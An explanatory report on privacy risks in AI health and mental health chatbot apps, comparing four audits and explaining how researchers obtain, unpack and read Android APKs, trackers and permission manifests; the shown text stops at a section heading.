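# Privacy Risks in AI Health Chatbot Apps: Auditing Them by Static Analysis

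## Where a health chatbot's data goes and what an outsider can inspect

A health chatbot app is a phone app that lets users chat with software about their mental or physical health. Some offer something close to therapy or coaching, some check symptoms, and others are journals or fitness programmes with a chatbot attached. Wysa, one of the larger mental health chatbots, has more than six million users in 105 countries and accepts users from the age of 13, according to Common Sense Media's 2026 risk assessment, *AI Mental Health Apps*. Writers on the subject raise privacy more often than any other ethical concern. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 101 articles on chatbots in the role of therapist and found that 62 discussed privacy or confidentiality, while 52 discussed safety and harm.

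A privacy audit of a health chatbot app tries to establish what information the app collects, who receives it and how well the developer protects it. The auditor is usually an outsider with no access to the company's servers. Researchers in this position rely heavily on static analysis, which means examining an app's files without running it. Much of the handling of a user's data takes place outside the app, so the method's value depends on which parts of the data's path the files reveal.

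### The path of a message

When a user sends the message "I have been having panic attacks", the app may first save it to the phone's storage so that the user can return to the conversation later. The app then encrypts the message and sends it over the internet to the backend, the servers and databases that the developer runs or rents. Encryption protects the message from anyone who intercepts it on the way, but the backend normally decrypts it to process it and may store it in a database with the rest of the conversation. Copies can also end up in server logs and backups.

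Many developers do not run their own language model. Their backend forwards the user's message, often with earlier parts of the conversation for context, to an AI provider, the company whose model writes the answer. The provider may keep a copy for a time, under terms it has agreed with the developer, which the user may never see. It returns the answer to the backend, which sends it to the phone and may also keep a copy.

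In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) at UC Irvine and UC Riverside tested the first part of this path. In the summer of 2026, they examined 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching. They typed a marked phrase, "PURPLE-CANARY-1234", into the apps' conversations and looked for it in the traffic leaving the phone. In the five apps that they could use and whose traffic they could decrypt, the phrase appeared in traffic to the app's own servers. The researchers could not follow it further, because a phone's traffic shows only the first hop. The journaling app Rosebud, for example, sends its requests to AI models from its own servers, where the researchers could not observe them. Rosebud's privacy policy lists three AI providers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq), so a single journal entry may exist on four systems, including Rosebud's own.

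Some apps also contact a provider directly from the phone. Rocky, a coaching chatbot, can speak its messages aloud by sending the text of each coaching message directly to Amazon Polly, a voice service. The app stores the audio in Amazon's cloud under a file name that contains the spoken sentence. The chatbot writes these messages, but its reply to a user with panic attacks is likely to mention them.

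A deletion request has to reach every copy of a user's data. Removing an app from the phone erases, at most, the data stored on the phone. Withdrawing an app from a store also does not by itself delete anything from its backend. During its testing in 2026, Common Sense Media saw two mental health chatbots, Earkick and Youper, disappear from app stores without notice to their more than three million users.

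### The route through other companies' code

Data can also leave the phone without passing through the developer's backend. Most developers use SDKs (software development kits), packages of ready-made code from other companies, to count users, report crashes, show advertisements or let people log in with a Facebook account. An SDK runs inside the app and can communicate directly with its maker's servers.

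Auditors call an SDK or internet address a tracker if it appears in a database of known trackers and is used for analytics, advertising, crash reporting or attribution (working out which advertisement led someone to install the app). Georgiou and colleagues found at least one tracker in each of the 25 apps, but because the term covers crash-reporting tools as well as advertising networks, the presence of a tracker does not by itself show that an app supplies data to advertisers.

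The data sent by this route is typically a record of events rather than the conversation. By default, Google's analytics SDK for apps collects screen views and sessions along with the advertising ID, a resettable identifier shared by all the apps on an Android phone. Facebook's SDK automatically logs installs and launches, and the terms of AppsFlyer, an attribution company, list advertising IDs, IP addresses and device IDs among the data it handles. A company with code in both a therapy app and a shopping app can use the advertising ID to link a person's activity in the two. It can then infer that a particular shopper is looking for mental health support without reading their conversations.

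The evidence for this second route is less direct than for the first. Georgiou and colleagues recorded which companies' servers the apps contacted but did not establish which identifiers each company received. They relied on the SDK makers' documentation for what the data contained, and developers can change the default settings.

### What the apps collect

Users supply some of the data knowingly, while the app or an SDK gathers the rest in the background. The examples in the table come from Georgiou and colleagues and from Wairimu and Iwaya's *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025). Wairimu and Iwaya, at Karlstad University in Sweden, studied 16 Android health chatbots and withheld the apps' names for legal reasons.

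| Kind of data | How the app obtains it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and journal entries | The user types them | Chats in Replika, journal entries in Rosebud |
| Mood scores | Regular check-ins | Mood tracking in MindDoc |
| Screening answers | Questionnaires about mental health, often at first use | Wysa, Youper, Stoic |
| Voice | Microphone | Voice journals in Rosebud |
| Images | Camera | Face scans and photographs of medical reports in two of the Karlstad apps |
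| Activity and sleep | Phone sensors or linked health services | Step and sleep tracking in Hapday |
| Contact and personal details | Sign-up forms | Email address, nickname, age range, gender |
| Device identifiers | Automatic collection by the app or its SDKs | Advertising ID, IP address |

Conversations contain the most detail, but mood scores and screening answers are easier to exploit in bulk. Someone with a copy of the database would have to read or process a long chat to learn that the user is depressed, whereas a questionnaire result can hold the same fact in a single sortable field.

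Apps often request personal information before a person starts using them. Georgiou and colleagues installed 25 apps, tried to open an account on each and noted everything the app requested before account creation or first use. Five apps required a code or an account from an employer, clinic or other organisation, which left 20 for this part of the study. Nine of the 20 presented mental health screening questions before account creation. Sixteen required an email address. Three (Happify, Aura and Sensa) requested age, gender and mental health answers together, enough for a fairly detailed profile of a person who had not yet decided whether to use the app.

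At the same stage, the Happify app told users that their answers "remain completely confidential", and Aura said answers were "private and will not be shared". Wysa and Youper made similar statements about nicknames and conversations.

In the researchers' view, this order of events takes sensitive data from people before they can review how the company will store or share it. This slightly overstates the problem, because each app's Google Play page linked to a privacy policy that users could have read before installing the app. The researchers also recorded only what the screens requested, not whether the answers left the phone at that moment. But few people are likely to read a policy before answering a question about their sleep, and someone who gives up at the registration screen may have no account to use when asking for the answers back.

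### Why the data is sensitive

Writers on mental health data often cite the breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider. In 2018 a hacker stole the company's patient database, which held information on about 33,000 people. The theft became public in 2020, when the hacker tried to extort the company and then wrote to patients, as The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* recounts. The hacker demanded 200 or 500 euros from patients, and about 20 paid, according to prosecutors cited by Newsday after the first verdict in 2024. Therapy notes appeared online. More than 24,000 people reported receiving extortion demands, and a lawyer for about 1,500 victims said that at least a few had died by suicide because of what the files contained.

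The criminal case ended in July 2026, when Finland's Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal of the convicted hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, and police issued a wanted notice so that he could serve the rest of his sentence (Kaleva, *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu*, 2026).

The Finnish data protection authority had meanwhile fined Vastaamo 608,000 euros. It found that the company had not taken basic measures to protect the records and must have known by March 2019 that they had gone missing, about a year and a half before it notified the authority, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (2022). Vastaamo went bankrupt in February 2021.

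Vastaamo was a chain of clinics whose patients spoke to human therapists, but the stolen records resemble chatbot conversations because both record in writing what people say when they expect confidentiality. Chatbot users may have less legal protection, since most such apps fall outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The case also shows a limit of static analysis. Vastaamo failed to protect a database on its own systems, and inspecting an app's installation file would not have revealed that failure or how long the company had known about the theft.

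General-purpose assistants now take in health records too. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT, which lets adult users in the United States connect Apple Health and medical records from hospital systems. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The company says it does not use the connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertisements.

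If a user disconnects a source from ChatGPT's health feature, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in the chat history, such as a blood test result, stays there until the user deletes those conversations. The data may also pass through another company before it reaches OpenAI. In the feature's first version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, medical records reached ChatGPT through a partner called b.well. An outsider can read the deletion terms but cannot check from a phone whether OpenAI follows them on its servers.

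### Three kinds of inspection

Reading the app's files is the least intrusive way to inspect it. An Android app comes as an APK, a file that contains the app's code, settings and resources such as images. The APK includes a manifest, where the developer declares the app's components, some of its security settings and the permissions it needs. A permission controls access to a function or a type of data. Android labels some permissions "dangerous", including those for the camera and microphone, because they can expose sensitive information. An app can use these only if the user grants them.

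An auditor can learn from these files which sensors the app may use, whose SDKs it contains, whether the developer has left a password or key in the code, and how the app is set up to store and send data. The auditor doesn't need an account or the company's cooperation, so they can examine even an app that admits only the patients of a particular clinic. But the files show only what the app could do, because it may never use some of its permissions or SDKs. The APK may contain the address of the backend that receives the message about panic attacks, but not the backend's records of what happened to the message next.

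In dynamic analysis, the auditor runs the app on their own phone, with an invented user, and captures the traffic. This can confirm that an app actually contacts an advertising company and, if the auditor can decrypt the connection, show what it sends. Decryption often fails. Georgiou and colleagues achieved it for eight of the 20 apps they could use; for the other 12, they could see where the data went but not read it. The method also covers only the features the auditor tries, and it cannot show where data goes after the first server. Wairimu and Iwaya combined dynamic analysis with static analysis and a manual reading of manifests and privacy policies, reasoning that running an app can expose weaknesses that its files do not.

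The remaining option is to send test requests to someone else's server. An auditor who finds a database address in an APK could request records from the database without logging in, and one who finds a key could test what it gives access to. These requests could show whether strangers can read the stored conversations, which the other methods cannot determine.

Auditors often avoid such tests because a successful one may show them real patients' words without those patients' consent. A test may also break laws against unauthorised access to computers, whatever the tester's motive. Wairimu and Iwaya state that they collected no personal data, did not tamper with servers and exploited no vulnerabilities. Georgiou and colleagues found a permanent key to the developer's Amazon account in Rocky's app. They did not use or keep the key, and in November 2026 they notified the developer and recommended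 revoking it. They can therefore report that the app contained the key and signed its speech requests with it, but not what else the key would have given access to.

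## Choosing the apps and opening their installation files

An audit's findings apply to the apps in its sample, and researchers choose those apps in different ways. Wairimu and Iwaya searched Google Play for health chatbots and kept 16. Georgiou and colleagues searched for mental health apps and kept 25. *Bad Diagnosis* (Myers, De Carli and colleagues, 2026) used a machine-learning classifier to collect more than 10,000 health apps of all kinds.

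Oversecured, a company that sells app-scanning software, carried out a fourth audit. Its report, *Security Researchers Find Vulnerabilities in Mental Health Apps* (2026), describes flaws in "the most popular" mental health apps but omits the number of apps and the rule for choosing them. Ticong (2026), in *Millions at Risk as Android Mental Health Apps Expose Sensitive Data*, reports that there were ten apps and gives the scan dates and a short description of each app.

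Two of the four teams used MobSF (Mobile Security Framework), a free scanner that checks an app's files for known trackers, risky settings and exposed passwords. The table also lists APKTool and Androguard, which unpack an APK and extract parts such as the manifest.

| Audit | Date | Apps | Selection | Main tools | Apps named? | Only chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wairimu and Iwaya | Searches in February and March 2025 | 16 | Keyword searches for health chatbots (81 automated results, plus a manual search) | APKTool, MobSF | No | Yes |
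| Georgiou and colleagues | Files collected July 2026 | 25 | Keyword searches for mental health apps with at least 10,000 downloads | Androguard, MobSF, traffic capture | Yes | No |
| Myers and colleagues | Files collected March to May 2024 | 10,688 | Classifier run on 500,000 app descriptions; free apps only | Own analysis software, automated test phones | A few examples; dataset online | No |
| Oversecured | Scans on 22 and 23 January 2026 | 10 | Popular mental health apps, no published rule | Own scanner | No | No |

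### What counts as a health chatbot

Only Wairimu and Iwaya's sample consists entirely of chatbots. They ran automated searches for "mobile health chatbot", "medical chatbot" and "fitness & wellness chatbot", then for a combination of the three. Each search could return at most 30 apps, so Google's ranking largely determined which apps they saw. A month later they searched by hand for "health chatbots" to catch popular apps that the first searches had missed. They discarded apps without a chatbot, which left 16, including medical, mental health and fitness chatbots. Percentages from this sample therefore don't describe therapy chatbots in particular, and each app accounts for about six percentage points.

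Georgiou and colleagues used the terms "therapy", "mental health", "CBT" (cognitive behavioural therapy), "counseling" and "emotional wellness", which also brought in meditation guides, mood diaries and video therapy. The number of chatbots among their 25 apps depends on the definition. The main text of their paper lists 10 apps as chatbots, while the appendix lists 11 because it moves Clarity, a self-help app with a chat feature, into that category. Going by their descriptions of how the apps work, 19 of the 25 include an AI chatbot.

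In a sample of 25 apps, one unusual app can shift the average. Talkie, which lets users role-play with AI characters, contains 21 of the 127 tracker SDKs the researchers counted. Excluding it as an entertainment app would lower the average from 5.1 SDKs per app to 4.4.

A search for "chatbot" can also be too broad. Wairimu and Iwaya criticise a 2024 study by Bao and colleagues of 91 "AI-based medical chatbots" because most of the apps were general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Poe. Many people ask such assistants about their health, but the privacy risks of these assistants are a separate question from those of apps that present themselves as health services.

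Store categories don't reliably identify health apps. Myers and colleagues defined a health app using guidance from the World Health Organization. Their definition covers apps that monitor health, help manage a disease, connect patients with clinicians or keep track of medication. Two people then labelled 5,000 apps by this definition. Only 71.5% of the apps that Google Play listed under "Medical" or "Health & Fitness" qualified. Some of the rest were delivery services that also carried prescriptions. The categories also missed health apps, including one for booking physiotherapy that Google Play listed under "productivity".

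The team trained a language model on the labelled apps and ran it on 500,000 descriptions from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps. The classifier was 94.6% accurate in testing, but the share of health apps among the 10,688 it selected could be much lower, because health apps made up 29% of the labelled set and are probably much rarer in the archive. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of the other apps, it would let in nearly 5,000, almost half the final sample. The true rate is probably lower, because a game is easier to rule out than a fitness programme, but it can't be worked out from the published accuracy.

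The sample is still far better than the smaller ones for describing health apps in general. It cannot show whether chatbots are better or worse than other health apps, because the team did not select chatbots or separate them from the rest. The same applies to *Your Doctor is Spying on You* (2025), which ran MobSF on 272 healthcare apps.

### Popular apps and obscure ones

A minimum number of installs keeps a study manageable and focuses it on apps that many people use. Georgiou and colleagues set theirs at 10,000 because they planned to try every app and read every privacy policy by hand. The same minimum would have removed more than half of the apps in Myers and colleagues' sample, where the median was about 2,000 installs.

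The choice of apps affects the results because popular and obscure apps differ. In that larger sample, apps with over a million installs requested an average of 1.24 permissions that their descriptions did not explain, compared with 2.79 for apps with fewer than 10,000 installs. The top 5% of apps accounted for 92% of all downloads, so an average across apps here overstates the number of unexplained permissions in the apps a typical user has.

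In a small sample, one rarely installed app can also account for a large share of the findings. Wairimu and Iwaya included less popular chatbots because they reasoned that a breach of even one could expose hundreds of people. The least installed of their 16 apps, with over 1,000 installs, contained more than a fifth of all the trackers they detected.

Install totals can also be misleading. According to Ticong, the ten apps that Oversecured scanned have more than 14.7 million installs combined, but one mood and habit tracker accounts for about ten million of them. The three products described as AI have about 2.5 million. Oversecured's founder predicted that smaller apps would have even more flaws. This is plausible, but the company published no comparison to support it.

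Language and availability narrow a sample further. Georgiou and colleagues searched the US store in English and left out Chinese mental health apps available through Chinese stores. They also dropped two apps that met their criteria but were no longer on Google Play: Sintelly, with over a million downloads, and ChatMind, with over five million. Conversations with these apps may still be on their developers' servers, so an audit limited to apps still in the store can miss some of the people at risk.

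### Paid apps and apps that need a code

Myers and colleagues collected only free apps, and Wairimu and Iwaya excluded apps that charged for their basic functions. These choices save money but probably bias a sample towards apps funded by advertising. Georgiou and colleagues included subscription apps and used a research payment card to start free trials.

They also kept the five apps that require a code or account from an organisation. One of them, Woebot, was once open to the public but has admitted only people invited by a healthcare provider or university since June 2025. Another, Limbic, interviews patients and writes a report for their clinician. Leaving these apps out would exclude many of the products that health services and employers recommend, whose users may have little choice of app.

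Static analysis can cover these apps too, but findings from the same study are then based on different numbers of apps. Georgiou and colleagues' results on embedded trackers cover 25 apps, while most of their results on network traffic cover 20.

### Downloading the file and recording what it is

An auditor needs the same file that users get and a record that lets others identify that file later. Georgiou and colleagues downloaded 22 of their 25 apps directly from Google Play with apkeep, a command-line tool, using an account created for the study. They gave the store the same phone model, language and time zone each time.

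These settings matter because two phones may receive different files for the same app. Many developers now upload an "app bundle" and let Google Play generate and sign the APKs, as Android Developers' *APK Expansion Files* explains. The phone may then receive a base APK plus several "split" APKs, such as one for its language and one for its processor type. OWASP's *Working with XAPK Files*, a guide from a non-profit software security organisation, advises opening the base and all the relevant splits together. An auditor who opens only the base may miss compiled code in the processor split.

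For each download, Georgiou and colleagues recorded three kinds of information:

- The **version name and version code**, the developer's labels for that release.
- The **signing certificate**, which identifies the key used to sign the app. Android normally rejects an update signed with a different key, so a matching certificate is good evidence that two files come from the same source.
- The **SHA-256 hash**, a long number calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single byte of the file produces a different hash, so another researcher can use it to confirm that they have exactly the same file.

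Without such a record, a finding can become impossible to check within weeks. The team downloaded the apps in July 2026, and Google Play had updated seven of them by the time the analysis began on 28 July. The researchers ran all their tests on the versions then installed on their phone, so the static and dynamic results described the same software. When they later told Rocky's developer about the exposed Amazon key, they could name two releases that contained it.

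Wairimu and Iwaya published no app names, versions or hashes, so others can repeat their method but can't check individual results. Myers and colleagues collected their files in spring 2024, more than two years ago, and 652 of the apps were no longer on Google Play by the time the team gathered store descriptions. Ticong reported that four of the ten apps Oversecured scanned were updated afterwards, in February 2026, but the researchers could not say whether the updates fixed the flaws.

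### Unofficial download sites

Georgiou and colleagues could not get three of their study's apps through their Google Play download tool, so they used the most recent copies they could find on AndroZoo and mirror sites, which offer APKs outside the official stores. Mirrors can be useful archives. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, which APK Mirror Site is the Largest* (Keating, Esposito Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) compared seven of them with the Google and Amazon stores and found more than ten million apps that Google Play did not offer. One mirror kept an average of 25 versions of each app.

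With so many copies available, it is easy to download the wrong file. The newest copy on a mirror may be older than the one on users' phones, and most of the mirrors accept uploads from the public. Of the nine stores and mirrors in the comparison, only two displayed an app's signing certificate and only one displayed its SHA-256 hash. An auditor can read the certificate from the file, but needs a trustworthy copy of the app to compare it with, such as an earlier version from Google Play. APKMirror makes a similar comparison before publishing a new version of an app it already carries.

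Other sites specialise in modified apps, often altered to unlock paid features. *ModZoo* (2024), a large study of these apps, reports that the people who modify them may also change the advertising code, permissions and certificate. It found that 23% requested additional permissions, and the scanning service VirusTotal flagged nearly 9% as malicious. Researchers reported on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2025) that the sites' operators do little or no security testing. An auditor who scanned a modified copy by mistake could blame a chatbot's developer for trackers that someone else had added.

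### Opening the APK

An APK is a ZIP archive, which any unzipping program can open. Hack The Box, a security training company, lists its main parts:

- `AndroidManifest.xml` is the manifest.
- `classes.dex` holds the main program as bytecode, a compact set of instructions that Android can run. Larger apps have several such files.
- `res` and `resources.arsc` hold resources such as screen layouts and text.
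- `assets` holds other files the developer has included, for example images, documents or a database.
- `lib` holds native libraries, which are code compiled for particular types of processor.

The manifest and program are in compiled formats, so unzipping the installation file doesn't make them readable. APKTool converts the manifest back into text and the program's bytecode into a low-level notation called smali. A decompiler such as jadx reconstructs approximate Java source code. Decompilers generally handle Android bytecode well, according to Y-Security's *Reverse Engineering and Tampering*.

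The auditor can then read the permissions in the manifest, search the program for the names of known SDKs, and look through all the files for web addresses and keys. In *Dissecting APKs from Google Play*, Ruiz Jiménez, Samhi and colleagues found over 1,000 file types in a collection of more than 400,000 APKs. They warn that researchers tend to concentrate on the manifest and bytecode and overlook the rest.

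### Code that resists reading

Developers often run their code through a tool that replaces meaningful names with short ones, so that `ChatHistoryUploader` might become `a.b.c`. The program works as before, but a reader has to work out what each part does. Renaming can also hide an SDK from MobSF, which detects trackers by their package names. Permissions remain visible because Android must read them, and web addresses usually survive unless the developer has encrypted them separately. Quarkslab's *Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild* explains that inspecting an app's code can help people clone it or remove its licence checks, so renaming is not evidence of bad faith.

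Native libraries are harder to read than bytecode because compilation discards more of the original structure. This matters for apps built with cross-platform frameworks, which let a developer write one program for Android and iPhone. Flutter, Google's framework, compiles most of the developer's code into a native library, while React Native apps include it as a JavaScript bundle, often in compiled form. A scanner designed for ordinary Android code may miss most of the code in these apps and therefore report few problems.

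Some of an app's content is either missing from the APK or unreadable in it. An app can fetch files when it starts, display a chat screen from a website, or load code at runtime from a file disguised as another type, a practice Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues also found. While running, Rosebud's journaling app downloads a list of the AI models it uses. Georgiou and colleagues found this list by capturing the app's traffic, and the list could change without an app update.

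### Why the audits use Android

All four audits examined Android apps. Georgiou and colleagues chose Android because it has 72% of the world's smartphone market and because the APK is an open format. Apple encrypts the main program of apps from its App Store, and the phone decrypts it only when running it. A researcher can unzip an iPhone app and read some of its settings, but to read the program itself, they must usually extract the decrypted copy from the memory of a jailbroken phone.

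Downloading an already decrypted copy is a risky shortcut because the app may have been altered. *Cracks in the Walled Garden*, a study of unauthorised iPhone app distribution, mainly in China, collected 8,216 listings of app files and found that most of the apps were legitimate ones with extra code inserted.

The iPhone version of a chatbot may contain different SDKs and follow different permission rules, so an Android audit cannot establish whether the iPhone version puts users' privacy at risk. However, both versions may send conversations to the same backend server, where a weakness would affect users of both.

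## Reading permissions: what the app may collect

The manifest lists every permission that the app might use. A typical entry takes one line:

`<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.RECORD_AUDIO" />`

A chatbot whose manifest contains this line can ask the user for access to the microphone. If the line is missing, Android will not let the app record sound. The line doesn't show what the access is for or whether the app has ever recorded anyone.

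### The four classes

Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* sorts permissions into classes according to what they protect:

- Normal permissions pose little risk to privacy, and Android grants them automatically when the user installs the app. Internet access is one of them.
- Signature permissions go only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app or operating system that defines the permission.
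- Dangerous permissions, such as those for location, contacts, the camera and the microphone, are the ones that the app must ask the user for while it is running.
- Special permissions cover particularly powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps. The user switches many of them on or off in the phone's settings.

None of these classes protects the conversation itself. The user types it into the app, so the app needs no dangerous permission to receive it, and the phone automatically grants permission to send it over the internet. In the study by Georgiou and colleagues, the mood tracker MindDoc and the journal Stoic declared neither the camera nor the microphone permission, yet users write about their state of mind in both. An app without the camera permission can also still get photographs by having the phone's own camera app take them.

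### From manifest entry to recording

Suppose a chatbot offers voice journals. The developer declares the microphone permission in the app's manifest. When the user first taps the record button, the app requests access, and Android asks the user to allow or deny it. If the user allows it, the app can start recording. Google advises developers to wait until the user tries to use the feature, when the reason for the request is obvious, but an app can also ask as soon as it opens.

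On phones with Android 5.1 or earlier, users grant all of an app's dangerous permissions when they install it, according to the Android Open Source Project. Three of the 16 chatbots that Wairimu and Iwaya examined could still be installed on such phones.

An auditor therefore has four separate facts to establish:

| Fact | Meaning | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The manifest lists the permission | The APK |
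| Requested | The app asks the user for it | The running app |
| Granted | The user has allowed it | The settings of that user's phone |
| Used | The app reads the data or switches on the sensor | The running app |

Studies often use "requests" to mean "declares", which can suggest that the app asks the user for a permission, even though a declaration is only a line in a file. Static analysis establishes with certainty only that the app declares the permission. An auditor can also search the decompiled code for instructions that ask for the microphone or start a recording, but the app may never run them. Georgiou and colleagues counted declarations and left actual use to future work.

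Whether a permission is granted depends on the user as well as the app. In *PrivacyAssist*, Nguyen, Di Tullio and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that reads the granted permissions from the phone itself. They had 200 volunteers install apps of their choice and respond to permission requests as they normally would. Such a tool could produce different results for two people with the same chatbot.

### What the chatbots declare

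The 16 chatbots that Wairimu and Iwaya studied declared 62 distinct permissions between them: 47 normal, 11 dangerous, three signature and one special. The most common dangerous permission was the one for showing notifications, which 13 apps declared. Eight apps declared permission to write to the phone's shared storage and seven to read from it. Six declared permission to use the camera and five the microphone. The camera count may be one too low, because in the paper's text, Wairimu and Iwaya discuss seven apps that asked for camera access.

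Camera and microphone permissions were more common in Georgiou and colleagues' sample, where 21 of the 25 apps declared at least one of them and 12 declared both. In Wairimu and Iwaya's sample, at most 12 of the 16 apps declared at least one, and fewer if any app declared both. The choice of apps probably explains part of the difference, since Georgiou and colleagues' later study included video therapy services and several products with voice features.

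Georgiou and colleagues found a functional reason for the permissions in 12 of the 21 apps. Four offered video therapy or coaching, two had voice journals, five had AI voice or chat features, and Youper let users upload a profile photo. Seven others (Aura, Rocky, Sensa, Yana, Clarity, Limbic and Neurofit) had no clear use for the permissions. The remaining two, Hapday and Happify, mentioned their permissions in their privacy policies, but the researchers listed no function for them.

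The figure of 12 is generous because the researchers counted apps, not individual permissions, so an app could be included even if its features didn't explain every permission it declared. Noah, an AI therapy chatbot, is among the 12 because it offers voice calls, which explain its microphone permission. It also declared the camera permission, which voice calls don't need.

At least four apps (Aura, Headspace, Headspace Care and Talkie) also declared permission to read and change the user's calendar. A service that books coaching sessions has an obvious use for this, but it is harder to see why Talkie, a role-playing app, would need it. Happify declared access to body sensors and physical activity.

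Twenty of the 25 apps also declared one or both of the older storage permissions, which can give access to the photo library on older versions of Android. To judge whether an app needed this access, Georgiou and colleagues compared similar products. Headspace Care, which connects users with psychiatrists by video, declared a storage permission, while the video coaching service BetterUp did not. Video sessions can therefore work without the photo library, though Headspace Care could still use it for something else, such as sending a picture to a clinician.

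Storage permissions are easy to overcount. Android has replaced the older ones with narrower permissions for images, video and audio. A developer can keep an old permission in the manifest but add `maxSdkVersion`, which sets the last version of Android that will grant it, as Android Developers explains. An auditor who counts the entry without checking this limit will report access that the app cannot get on a recent phone.

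Wairimu and Iwaya take the older permissions as a sign that developers are unaware of current storage rules. But ten of the 16 apps they studied could run on Android 7.0 or earlier, where the newer permissions don't exist. Developers who support those versions may have kept the older permissions deliberately.

### Judging need from a store description

Researchers can try 25 apps one by one and judge what each needs, but Myers and colleagues had more than 10,000 health apps, so they automated the judgement. They started with a public dataset of 24,724 sentences from app descriptions, in which people had marked the permissions a reader could infer from each sentence. For instance, "Scan your meal to count calories" would imply access to the camera. The team trained a language model on these sentences and ran it on the health apps' Google Play descriptions.

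For each app, the team then subtracted the permissions the model had predicted from those in the manifest:

permission gap = declared permissions − permissions predicted from the description

If a fitness app declares the camera, location and microphone permissions but its description suggests only location, its gap is two, because the description doesn't suggest the camera or microphone. The dataset covered 16 permissions, so the team ignored all others.

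Of the 10,036 apps still on Google Play when the team collected the descriptions, 69.15% had at least one permission in the gap. The median gap was two permissions. One of the paper's examples is a fitness tracker with more than 163 million downloads. Its manifest included permissions for call logs and contacts, although its description mentioned step counting, activity monitoring and health tips.

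The paper also reports unexplained access to the camera in 50.5% of apps, the microphone in 34.9% and location in 52.9%. The location figure is probably too high. It appears to come from a count of 10,914 location requests, which is more than the number of apps. Android has separate permissions for precise and approximate location, so an app that declares both would count twice.

A larger problem is that the method treats a permission as unjustified if the description doesn't hint at it. For example, a chatbot may let users dictate their messages while its whole description is "A calm companion for anxious days". Nothing in that description relates to the microphone, so the method treats the microphone permission as unjustified. If the developer adds "Speak your journal entries aloud", the method will probably treat the permission as justified, although the app has not changed.

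The model scored 0.99 on one standard measure of accuracy and about 0.81 on another that is more demanding when most permissions don't apply to most sentences. Both scores measure how well the model reproduces people's readings of a description, not whether the app needs the permission.

The size of the gap also suggests that many descriptions leave features out. By this method, about four in five declared camera and microphone permissions were unexplained. Georgiou and colleagues, who knew what their apps did, found a reason in 12 of 21 apps. The samples are too different for a direct comparison, but a telemedicine service may well need a camera without mentioning it in its advertising.

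Even the fitness tracker may have a reason to request call logs and contacts. Apps that work with a smartwatch can use them to show who is calling, and another health app in the sample offers call and text notifications on the user's device, according to its description. If the tracker does something similar, its developer still failed to tell people before they installed it.

Nguyen and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to compare an app's granted permissions with its description and its Data Safety section, the developer's summary of data practices on Google Play. To check the tool, four master's students reviewed 100 apps by hand and found false alarms in 10% of them, mainly in apps with several purposes, such as LinkedIn. Health chatbots often combine a journal, a mood tracker and a coaching service, so the tool may raise false alarms for them too.

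Description length may also partly explain why popular apps had smaller gaps than obscure ones in Myers and colleagues' sample, since companies with popular apps can probably afford to write fuller descriptions. Comparing apps with descriptions of similar length would help separate restraint in requesting permissions from better marketing.

The 69.15% figure is therefore better evidence about what users can learn from a store page than about whether apps have unnecessary access. Most health apps have at least one permission in the manifest that a reader would not expect from the description.

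### Limbic's inherited microphone permission

Limbic's manifest includes the microphone permission, which would be useful for a chatbot that interviews patients, but Georgiou and colleagues found no feature that used it. In November 2026 they sent their findings to the developers of all 25 apps, and Limbic was one of three that replied within days. The company said that the app does not use the microphone or ask users for access to it. The permission came from Intercom's SDK, which Limbic uses for in-app customer support.

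An app can request a permission that its developer didn't add. An SDK may have its own manifest, and the tool that builds the app merges all the manifests into one, as Android Developers' *Manage manifest files* explains. The merged file doesn't show where each entry came from, so an auditor who reads in it that a mental health app requests microphone access can't tell whether the developer or an SDK added the request.

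Intercom's own records support this account. According to its *Releases*, version 15.7.0 of its SDK, released in March 2024, let people dictate messages to customer support. Within a month, app developers were complaining about a new microphone permission. One said in *Microphone permission now required for Android?*, a forum thread started by JT (2024), that the permission kept their app off tablets without microphones and that Intercom's instructions did not mention it. An Intercom engineer confirmed that the permission was for dictation in reply to kagan (2024), *Android sdk requires android.permission.RECORD_AUDIO in the new version*.

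Limbic's reply also confirmed that the permission was in the genuine app, which had been in doubt because the file came from an unofficial source.

The claim that the app never asks for the microphone is harder to check. Another developer, Augustin, in *[Android] Problem with new feature voice to text input*, reported that tapping Intercom's microphone button produced a message about a permission that their app did not have. The message seemed to come from the SDK, so a search of Limbic's own code might miss a request that Intercom's code can make. Intercom has since added voice notes, which are recorded messages that the SDK turns into text (Intercom, 2025). Opening the support chat in Limbic would show whether it has a microphone button, but the researchers could not get past the app's access code.

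Limbic said it would remove the permission in an upcoming release. Developers have long been able to do this themselves. CommonsWare's *Hey, Where Did These Permissions Come From?* (2015) describes an instruction that keeps an SDK's permission out of the merged manifest:

`<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.RECORD_AUDIO" tools:node="remove" />`

This may break the feature that needs the permission. One developer who overrode Intercom's entry found that the microphone icon stayed on the screen.

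Zendesk's support SDK has had the same effect as Intercom's. In *Android Support SDK version 5.1.1 is adding multiple permissions to our manifest* (2024), a customer reported that the SDK had added permissions for images, video and audio. An SDK's maker can fix such a problem for all its customers at once. In August 2026, Zendesk dropped an old storage permission from one of its SDKs, according to its *Release Notes*.

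Noah's developer also told Georgiou and colleagues that the app doesn't use the camera or the activity-recognition permission, which gives access to movements such as walking. It said it had asked its programmers to correct the manifest and the privacy policy, but it didn't explain how the permissions got into the manifest. In both cases, the only evidence that the permissions went unused is the company's own statement.

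### Whether an unused permission is a privacy failing

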